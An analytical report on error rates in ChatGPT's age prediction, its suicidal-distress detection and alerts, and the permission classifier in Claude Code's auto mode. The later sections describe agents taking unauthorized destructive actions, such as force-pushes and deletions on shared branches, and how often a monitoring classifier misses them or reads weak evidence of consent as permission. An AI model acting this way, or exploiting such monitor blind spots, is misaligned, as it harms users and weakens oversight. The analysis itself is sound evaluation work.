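Many of these users objected less to the extra step than to handing over personal data because a chatbot had got their age wrong. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another promised to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Some suspected that teen safety was a pretext for demanding identification from everyone later, and others feared that OpenAI might train its models on what they submitted.

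OpenAI responds that it never sees the selfie or the ID. Persona deletes them within seven days of verification, and users may cover the ID number before uploading the document. Users can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections without verifying, although OpenAI also mentions a separate notice that makes verification mandatory, sometimes with a deadline.

If Persona does what OpenAI describes, this answers the fear about training on selfies fairly well, but it answers the wider objection only partly. TechRadar understood that Persona passes back a yes or no, but according to OpenAI's more recent help page, OpenAI receives and stores a date of birth or an age prediction. Users also have to trust a second company with their face for up to a week. Those users are mostly adults whom the system mistook for minors, since adults it classifies correctly are never asked to verify their age.

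### The adult mode that never launched

Sam Altman announced the erotic mode on X in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, he did not warn his staff, and OpenAI had introduced its advisory council on well-being only hours before the announcement. The Journal also reported that he expected erotic content to help growth and revenue. The first version would have allowed erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video.

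OpenAI postponed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In January, it briefed the council on its plans, and the members unanimously objected. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the Journal's description of them as "furious". In early March the company delayed the launch again, saying that it wanted to focus on other products but that the feature was still coming. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

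The Journal reported that the age prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so at that error rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but those who did could have gotten it without having to trick the system.

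The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different figure from internal tests, an error rate of about 10%, meaning roughly one user in ten could end up in the wrong group. Both figures could be correct. For example, if 100 of 1,000 users were minors, and the system missed 12 of them and wrongly flagged 88 adults, it would misclassify 12% of minors and 10% of all users. Half of the people in the teen version would then be adults. This is only one way to reconcile the figures, and the 10% may instead be a looser estimate of the same error rate.

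We also learn little about a classifier's quality from its miss rate unless we know how many adults it flags. OpenAI could have cut the 12% to almost nothing by putting nearly everyone in the teen version. The figure does show that, at the setting OpenAI was using, an "adult" classification was not safe enough to unlock explicit material. The earlier calculation with the same miss rate came out in favor of the restrictions and against the unlock.

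### Which permission rested on which check

Anyone the system predicts to be an adult gets the ordinary adult version without having to prove their age. Under OpenAI's 2025 plan, verification is for people in the teen version who want to leave it.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI relied on AI-based age prediction rather than hard identity checks to control access to erotic chats. Adults whose history indicated their age would have got access without showing an ID, but they would have had to verify first if their age was unclear. The 12% figure also caused such alarm because minors misclassified by their chat habits would not have faced the further check that a document requirement for everyone would have provided.

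A Crítica described the plan slightly differently, saying it depended on mechanisms that could verify age and keep minors out. OpenAI never released the feature, so it could have adopted a stricter check before launch, but nothing in the public reporting suggests it had chosen one by March.

### Two kinds of objection

The errors in age prediction and the feared emotional harm are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Newspapers tended to report them as a single story about a product in trouble.

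The council's main worry would remain even if OpenAI checked every ChatGPT user's passport instead of predicting age from chats, which would make the 12% figure irrelevant. Its members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence. One of them, pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". Those fears apply to lonely adults as much as to teenagers. OpenAI's own employees raised similar concerns about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and chats that crowd out real relationships.

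Even if long-term studies found erotic chats harmless for adults, OpenAI would still not be justified in giving them to 12% of minors. The council also made this point, predicting that minors would get around whatever protections the company built.

Engineers also found that a model trained to avoid sexual content was hard to retrain to produce it. When they used datasets with sexual material, the model produced illegal scenarios too, which they struggled to filter out. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" for a company that risked damaging its reputation and already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. The age-prediction errors made that risk look worse, because several US states require proof of age for adult material.

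It is hard to know which objection decided the matter, though The Next Web thought it may have been the investors'. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would first study, over the long term, how erotic conversations and attachment to a chatbot affect people, and only then decide whether to release the feature. A better age classifier would not meet that condition, so improving age prediction probably won't be enough to bring adult mode back.

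The plan had made no visible progress by the fall. In September, A Crítica described OpenAI as still studying the idea, while requests for erotic content were still subject to the existing restrictions. OpenAI's help page on age prediction describes a teen version and an ordinary adult version, but no more explicit one. The 12% figure dates from before the shelving, and OpenAI has promised to keep refining the model, so today's rate could be better, or worse if the company has since tried to put fewer adults in the teen version.

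Shelving adult mode made it much less harmful for the system to mistake a minor for an adult, since that minor today gets only the ordinary adult ChatGPT.

### Challenge 25, a deliberate buffer

In Britain, where the legal age for buying alcohol is 18, many shops ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. The cashier then only has to avoid mistaking a 17-year-old for someone of 25, which is easier than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

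Software that estimates age from a photo can follow the same rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested such software since 2014. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) call the general rule "Challenge-T" in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. The software lets a person through if it estimates their age at T or above and sends everyone else to another check, such as showing an ID. For a legal age of 18, T is commonly 25.

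The false positive rate is the share of people under the legal age whom the software estimates at T or older. They pass without a further check, which this report calls a false unlock. The false negative rate is the share of people over the legal age whom the software estimates below T. These adults have to take the second check, and the error becomes a false restriction if they have no ID or won't show it.

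The buffer is necessary because the estimates are rough. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a mean error of 3.08 years in NIST's tests. A 17-year-old who looks only slightly old for their age could pass if the cut-off were 18, but with a cut-off of 25, the software would have to overestimate their age by more than seven years. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that the mean error is the wrong number for choosing the cut-off, because it doesn't show how often the software overestimates by that much.

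The false positive rates have fallen quickly. In the first results of NIST's current evaluation, published in May 2024, six algorithms wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds at Challenge 25, using photos taken in US immigration offices. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That figure probably also refers to 17-year-olds, since the 2024 range did.

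Biometric Update's report on the May 2026 results also gives one algorithm's false negative rates, 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, but not the ages they cover. False negative rates are far higher for young adults than the average for all adults. The latest detailed breakdown by age is in the August 2025 edition of the NIST report. The table shows results for the French company Idemia's algorithm, which then had the lowest false positive rate at age 17.

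| | Challenge 25 | Challenge 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds who pass | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 17-year-olds who pass | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 18-year-olds who need a second check | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| 20-year-olds who need a second check | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| Adults aged 18 to 71 who need a second check | 14.0% | 19.4% |

At Challenge 25, the software keeps out 98% of 17-year-olds, but it also sends almost every 18-year-old to show ID. This is because a face doesn't change much between 17 and 18, not because the algorithm failed, so a rule that stops nearly all of one group will stop nearly all of the other. With this buffer, the check is useful for 40-year-olds but close to useless for people who have just turned 18, who may be among the keenest to get in.

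Raising the challenge age to 28 stops another 12 of every 1,000 17-year-olds and sends another 54 of every 1,000 adults to a second check. Raising it again to 31 would send 57 more adults per 1,000 to a second check and could stop at most the 7 in 1,000 17-year-olds who still pass. Each increase affects about the same number of additional adults but protects fewer additional minors than the last. Lowering the challenge age to 22 would send only 8.5% of adults to a second check. As in the threshold formulas, the best challenge age depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

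Hanaoka and colleagues also publish a single weighted average for minors at each challenge age. They say it gives the most weight to 17-year-olds, on the assumption that older teenagers are more likely to try to get through. The published values don't match this description. For the 2025 algorithm from Yoti, a British company, applying the described weighting to the rates for each age gives an average of about 5% at Challenge 25. The published value is 1.6%, which is what you get by giving the most weight to 14-year-olds. A company that chose its challenge age from the published averages would underestimate how many older teenagers get through.

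A single buffer also protects some groups much better than others. At Challenge 25, the same Yoti algorithm passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia and 2% of the boys. Error rates also vary with image quality. In the first round of tests, the best false positive rate was 4.7% on immigration-office photos but 13.0% on webcam pictures from border crossings, Biometric Update reported. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, found that the ranking of algorithms still changes with demographics, image resolution and the threshold. NIST used stored photos of people who weren't trying to fool anyone, so its error rates don't account for makeup, disguises and other tricks people use against age checks.

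### Why the two methods' error rates can't be swapped

Dermalog's 1.7% and ChatGPT's 12% are not comparable, so they don't show that a selfie is seven times as reliable as a chat history.

Behavioral prediction uses weeks or months of account activity, while face estimation uses only a picture. The first may therefore misclassify a 17-year-old who writes like an adult, and the second may misclassify one with a full beard. The two percentages also describe different groups. The 12% covers minors on ChatGPT in general, while NIST's figure most likely covers only 17-year-olds, the hardest age to classify, in official photographs.

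Above all, the 1.7% depends on a seven-year buffer and a fallback for people who fall inside it. Without the buffer, face estimation would let through many more minors. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how wide a buffer its behavioral system uses, or whether "18" means a best guess of 18 or something closer to 25. A comparable buffer would help behavioral prediction miss fewer minors, but it would also put many more adults in the teen version.

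Persona's selfie check also needs its own figures. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the estimated age a user must reach to pass, and Persona isn't among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results.

The selfie check can't reduce the 12% in the current product, however accurate it is. Only people whom ChatGPT has placed in the teen version have a reason to take it, and the missed minors are already in the adult version. To protect them, OpenAI would have to ask users it already believed to be adults for a selfie before unlocking anything explicit. If OpenAI used Challenge 25, nearly every 18-year-old would also need an ID.

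## Distress detection, where a high score calls for both caution and franker help

A high score for suicidal distress should restrict some responses and permit others, whereas age prediction permits more only as the risk score falls. When distress scores high, ChatGPT should withhold details about methods and stop role play in which a character longs to die. It should also ask whether the user intends to kill themselves and whether they have a plan, questions that would be intrusive in an ordinary chat. It can help them write a safety plan, a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to call and ways to keep dangerous things out of reach.

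A chatbot that responds to a high distress score with only a refusal and a hotline number is being cautious, but it isn't giving the franker help the person also needs. That help is justified only if talking openly about suicide doesn't make things worse.

### Does asking do harm?

Research doesn't support the idea that asking about suicidal thoughts can strengthen them, though many health professionals believe it, according to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* *What’s the harm in asking?* reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't. The questions had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress, either immediately or later. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and also found no significant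 harm.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* even found a small benefit. Across 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations after people encountered suicide-related content, and the drop was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The analysis compares the same people before and after, so some may have been getting better anyway, which makes the result stronger evidence against harm than for a benefit.

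*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarizes a randomized trial in which Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Students who got the questions were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterward. High-risk students, such as those with depression or a previous suicide attempt, were no worse off for being asked, and some measures of distress and suicidal behavior were lower.

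These studies mostly involved surveys, screening programs and research interviews, where someone usually had a plan for helping people who said yes. They provide weaker support for having a chatbot ask the question when it has no useful help to offer.

Asking directly about suicide can also improve detection. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, researchers built software that uses adults' written answers to judge how much support they need. Adding an explicit question about suicide made the software significantly more accurate, because people often don't bring the subject up on their own. The researchers caution that part of the gain came from how they measured accuracy, since therapists had rated each person's need for support right after assessing self-harm and suicidality. Still, a direct question seems to be an unusually good step-up check, because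 it is far less of a burden on the user than showing an ID and may help the person as well as clarify the score.

### From a flagged message to a worried parent

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer on the context before answering, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late October 2025 the company was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

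This is the reverse of Claude Fable's fallback to a less capable model, because a suicidal user needs whichever model handles the conversation best.

The next step is to involve other people. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* give the current rules, which differ by age.

| | Linked teen account | Adult account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the message | The linked parent or guardian | One adult, whom the user invites and who accepts within a week |
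| Default | On once the accounts are linked | Off until the user sets it up |
| Concerns | Self-harm, disordered eating, and deactivation of the account over violence | Suicide |
| Human review first | Yes, though the process may differ for deactivations | Yes |
| Warning to the user | The rules mention none | ChatGPT says that it may notify the contact |
| Who can end the arrangement | Either side, but the parent hears if the teen unlinks | Either side |

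Parents and trusted contacts don't get a transcript. For adults, no reviewer sees the conversation and no one notifies the trusted contact unless the user first gets the warning. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews within an hour.

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise an alarm when a teenager was not in real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teen's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

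Age prediction affects which of these rules apply. When ChatGPT identifies a linked teen account as an adult's, the link ends and the safety notifications stop. ChatGPT tells the parent, but the account has no replacement contact until the user chooses one. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult could therefore lose the distress alerts along with the content filters, even if the distress detector works perfectly.

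### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 with those of older models, including GPT-4o. An automated grader also scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

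| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, by experts' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Responses the automated grader accepted, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Responses the automated grader accepted, new version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
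| Estimated drop in faulty responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers those with implicit signs. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the share of users hadn't changed, this group would include about 1.5 million people a week.

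The improvement is large on every measure, but they all measure how well the model answers. The new model got 9% of suicide conversations wrong on a test that OpenAI had filled with cases likely to cause failures, so its failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. The 91% score measures how often the model follows OpenAI's written guidelines, which some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

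None of the figures show what share of suicidal users the detector finds. OpenAI described the tradeoff between precision (how many flagged conversations really are unsafe) and recall (how many unsafe conversations the system flags), but gave no number for either. Its estimate of 0.15% also leaves out anyone who hides their suicidal plans from ChatGPT.

### Seven false alarms for each real case

OpenAI compares detecting distress to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 1,500 of every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

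| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of planning or intent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of flagged users belong to the risky group, so there are about seven false alarms for each real case. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 740 ordinary users.

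Whether 12% is good enough depends on what action follows the flag. Suppose a needless question about suicide does a user 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 50 units of good. By the same algebra as for age restrictions, ChatGPT should ask whenever the risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a needless message to a parent does 30 units of harm and a needed one does 100 units of good, the threshold is 30/130, or about 23%. Under these assumptions, a 12% risk justifies asking the question but not messaging a parent.

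Human reviewers can close this gap. If they dismissed 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real cases, they would approve 1,714 messages, 71% of them correctly. But they would also turn away 135 people in the risky group, in addition to the 150 the detector missed. The system would miss 19% of the risky group, almost twice the share missed by the detector alone. A company that wants few false alarms and few misses can't get both just by adding a reviewer after the detector.

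This is a reason to start the private responses at a low score. ChatGPT can ask a direct question or offer to write a safety plan without waiting for a reviewer, because neither reveals anything to anyone outside the conversation.

### What outside testers found

The best-known test of the teen alerts came a year after OpenAI's evaluation. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the new version missed more than one in four crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made.

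The institute's testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent got an alert. Parents got alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported two alerts in total.

Two alerts from 450 prompts don't establish a 0.4% detection rate, because one alert can cover many prompts and not every prompt warranted one. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson also objected to the method, saying that new account links take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

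The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a statement is. An activation delay could produce a similar pattern, since only older accounts would have working links, but it can't explain the accounts Siegel mentioned. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, parents who link accounts because of an immediate worry may not get an alert until the next day.

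Some things had improved. Siegel told NPR that answers in crisis situations were generally shorter and better in substance. The version also refused to give weight-loss instructions without knowing the teen's weight, which matters for someone with an eating disorder.

But the teen protections only apply to accounts on the teen version. The institute registered test accounts with adult ages and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

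### Normal lab results and a missing crisis banner

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes another test, a *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions, in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 medical scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance to make 16 versions of each scenario, and collected 960 responses.

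AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool under-triaged 52% of true emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. Making all its advice more cautious would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage. The tool did well on cases of intermediate urgency and on textbook emergencies such as strokes. The 52% comes from many versions of a small number of emergencies, so it is a rough guide to how often the tool would fail real patients.

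Recognizing danger did not always lead to acting on it. In one asthma case, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that in a watchdog group's earlier tests, ChatGPT typically warned supposed 13-year-olds against drugs, extreme diets or self-injury and then gave them detailed plans anyway.

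ChatGPT Health was also more likely to give less urgent advice when other people in a scenario played down the symptoms. The odds were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with crisis hotlines when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. In a study reported in heise's *ChatGPT Health*, the banner appeared reliably for vague, passive statements, but usually not when a patient described a concrete plan and also gave normal lab results. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

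The lab results may explain much of this. Ramaswamy told Medical Brief about a 27-year-old patient who said he had been thinking about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared when the patient described only his symptoms. The tool may therefore have missed the danger because of normal but irrelevant lab results, not because it treats a plan as safer than a vague thought.

Either explanation makes it harder to choose a threshold. If a detector scores the most dangerous cases below milder ones, a threshold low enough to catch them will also flag all the milder cases, so the designer has to fix the ranking before setting the threshold. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health and that it keeps updating the model. The first point is less convincing, because people do paste lab results into health chatbots. The second is fair, since the researchers tested the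 tool at a single point in time.

### Detecting distress is easier than predicting suicide

Even a detector that interpreted every message correctly could not predict who will die by suicide. Several researchers had called the expression of suicidal thoughts one of the most important predictors of suicide, but Hubers, Moaddine and colleagues pointed out that nobody had firmly established how strong the link was in different populations.

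Formal risk ratings have done poorly too. In 2016 Matthew Large and colleagues pooled long-term studies that had sorted psychiatric patients into higher and lower risk groups. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 1% of the others. Still, almost 19 in 20 high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of all the suicides were among patients rated lower risk.

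Based on evidence of this kind, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells health service staff in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It says they should instead ask what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

Distress detection is compatible with this advice. A user who writes that they have a plan for tonight needs a response now, whether or not a model could predict their death over five years. The clinical evidence is mainly a reason not to treat a low score as reassurance. Offering more help to people who score high is reasonable, as long as people who score low can still get a direct question or a crisis number when they ask for help.

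### Altman's case for relaxing the rules

Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports that, in the post announcing adult mode, Sam Altman also said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He said this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Because the company had since mitigated the serious issues and had new tools, he said, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Users would be able to choose a more human style, including one that acts like a friend.

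The argument's main point is sound. Very few users are suicidal in any given week, so rules that make every conversation colder mostly hurt people who don't need them. If the product can recognize the few who do, it can apply the stricter rules only to them.

But as with unlocking adult material, each miss then does more harm, because a suicidal user the detector misses gets the relaxed version instead of the careful one. In the table, relaxing the rules for everyone who isn't flagged benefits 988,515 ordinary users and exposes 150 people at risk. This is worthwhile only if the harm to each missed person is less than about 6,600 times the benefit to each ordinary user.

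That margin is less generous than it may sound, because the benefit is a slightly more enjoyable chatbot and the harm could include a higher chance of death. If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, the detector can miss at most 6.6% of the risky group, and if it is 100,000 times, the limit is about 0.7%. The Youth AI Safety Institute's finding of one in four missed referrals gives some reason to doubt that such limits are easy to meet, though it comes from a later product for teenagers and isn't a miss rate for ordinary use.

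Restrictions also differ in whether they depend on detecting distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give anyone instructions for suicide or self-harm, so that protection doesn't depend on detection. Deciding when to allow a warmer personality does, and the detector may be late as well as wrong. A lonely user can spend months growing attached to a friendly chatbot before writing anything that would raise a distress score. By then the warmer personality may already have contributed to the harm.

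Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, answered Altman in a *New York Times* essay later that October. He argued that people deserved proof that the company had dealt with the mental health problems, not just its word. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, but no figures from earlier months to show whether things were improving. Its results support the claim that its model had become better at answering distressed users. Altman's argument also depended on the company being able to find those users, and the published figures don't show that it could.

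### When people learn to hide

A false alarm can endanger a teenager who is upset because of a violent parent, since the alert goes to that parent. The message contains no transcript, but it reveals that the teen has been discussing self-harm, and the parent may demand to know the rest. The teen can unlink the accounts beforehand, but ChatGPT notifies the parent of that too. Adults have more control because they choose their own contact, although a friend who gets one mistaken alert may take the next one less seriously.

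Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her death is a strong argument for notifications, since the people who might have helped didn't know. But someone who is hiding such thoughts from their family may stop telling ChatGPT once it might tell the family. Clinicians know this problem well, because some patients who have decided to attempt suicide make every effort to conceal it.

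When users hide their distress, a detector can look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk learn to avoid explicit statements. The detector still catches 90% of the remaining 1,200, so its measured accuracy doesn't change. But it now finds 1,080 people instead of 1,350, and its real miss rate rises from 10% to 28%. The company would see the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, and might think its users were doing better.

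Those 300 people would also lose help that doesn't involve telling anyone else, because ChatGPT would have less reason to ask about their plans or suggest a safety plan. OpenAI's warning to adults before a human review is more honest than a secret alert, but it also shows users what kind of statement triggers an alert. The company could check whether warnings make people hold back by comparing how openly they write before and after their first one, although someone who stops mentioning suicide may be hiding it or may have recovered. An anonymous survey asking users whether they hold back would help distinguish the two.

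## Classifiers that approve or block an AI agent's actions

Age prediction and distress detection affect what a user can get from a chatbot. Claude Code is an agent that can also edit files, run commands and change systems that other people depend on. In Manual mode, it asks the user before taking most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

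The classifier removes human review for actions it labels safe, so a false unlock lets a dangerous action run without anyone checking it.

### From a request to a running command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains what happens when a developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) and the agent decides to delete branches from a server the whole team shares.

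Auto mode first checks the action against the allow rules, which let many actions run without a classifier call. These rules cover tools that only read or search, edits to files inside the project (which developers can usually undo through its version history), and actions the user has narrowly permitted, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the commands that can do the most damage would then bypass the classifier. No allow rule covers deleting a shared branch, so that action goes to the classifier.

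The fast first stage gives a one-word verdict on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to err toward blocking, which works like a low restriction threshold. If the verdict is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material in a slower second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which uses more compute, is rarely necessary.

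Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the classifier did worse in tests when it had the extra material. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly requested because it didn't receive their messages.

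In the branch example, the second stage should block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then gets the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

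This return to the user is auto mode's step-up check, and it limits how many times the agent can attempt a dangerous action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 43%. The true chance is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

### Hard limits

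Anthropic's configuration guide separates blocks that a user can lift from blocks that nobody can lift within auto mode. A "soft" block covers destructive actions that a user may sometimes want, such as a force-push, which overwrites a branch's recorded history. An exception in the settings or a specific request can override a soft block, but not a "hard" one. The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

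A hard block applies regardless of consent, but it only stops actions that the classifier recognizes as prohibited. In the March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Administrators can set a firmer limit by listing forbidden commands. Claude Code blocks any command that matches the list before the classifier runs, so no risk score, however low, can unlock the command.

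Few rules fit this format, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. An automated count found a matching built-in control for 16.6% of the rules, and for only 6.9% of those about authorization and approval. Human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches in a sample, so the true share is probably below 10%. A permission pattern can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", because it checks the command and not the contents of the files. Most written rules therefore depend on a model interpreting them correctly.

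### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false restrictions on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured false unlocks on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
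| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any the first missed. Adding it reduces false restrictions and increases false unlocks, as raising the restriction threshold would.

The 17% is nine cases out of 52, so the plausible range is about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

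To see what the rates mean in practice, suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 50 of them are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, out of 9,950 | 846 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 50 | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 5% | 51% |

With both stages, about 8 or 9 dangerous actions run, though the sample is small and the number could be from 5 to 15. The second stage unblocks 806 safe actions and about 5 more dangerous ones, or one dangerous action for every 155 safe ones. By the threshold arithmetic used earlier for age prediction, this is worthwhile only if a false unlock is less than about 155 times as bad as a false restriction.

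A false restriction usually leads to one retry, so the ratio could easily be higher than 155 on a system that holds customers' data. But the first stage alone would be close to unusable for long tasks. With a false restriction rate of 8.5%, it would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 safe actions, compared with about 5,000 for the full pipeline. Users who had to approve commands by hand that often might turn off auto mode and skip the checks entirely.

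These rates describe the March version, whose default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's later guide allows this by default in the repository where the user is working. Blocking such a push can therefore count as correct under the March rules but as a false restriction under the later ones.

### When a request looks like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as permission. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to force-push. The classifier recognizes the force-push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

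The current guide is more explicit about what a user has authorized. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. This rule is harder to apply to deletions, because a user can explicitly ask for a deletion without specifying which files. Anthropic tried to fix the problem in March by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

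A stricter rule on consent would not help when the user authorizes a command without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases from a test of auto mode. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Auto mode allowed both commands because the user had requested exactly those commands.

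The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and giving the reviewing model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update. The reports barely affected the median approval time and raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019. The reports address hidden danger, but a report that a command deleted 12 files doesn't show whether the user wanted them deleted.

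### People and the classifier on the same commands

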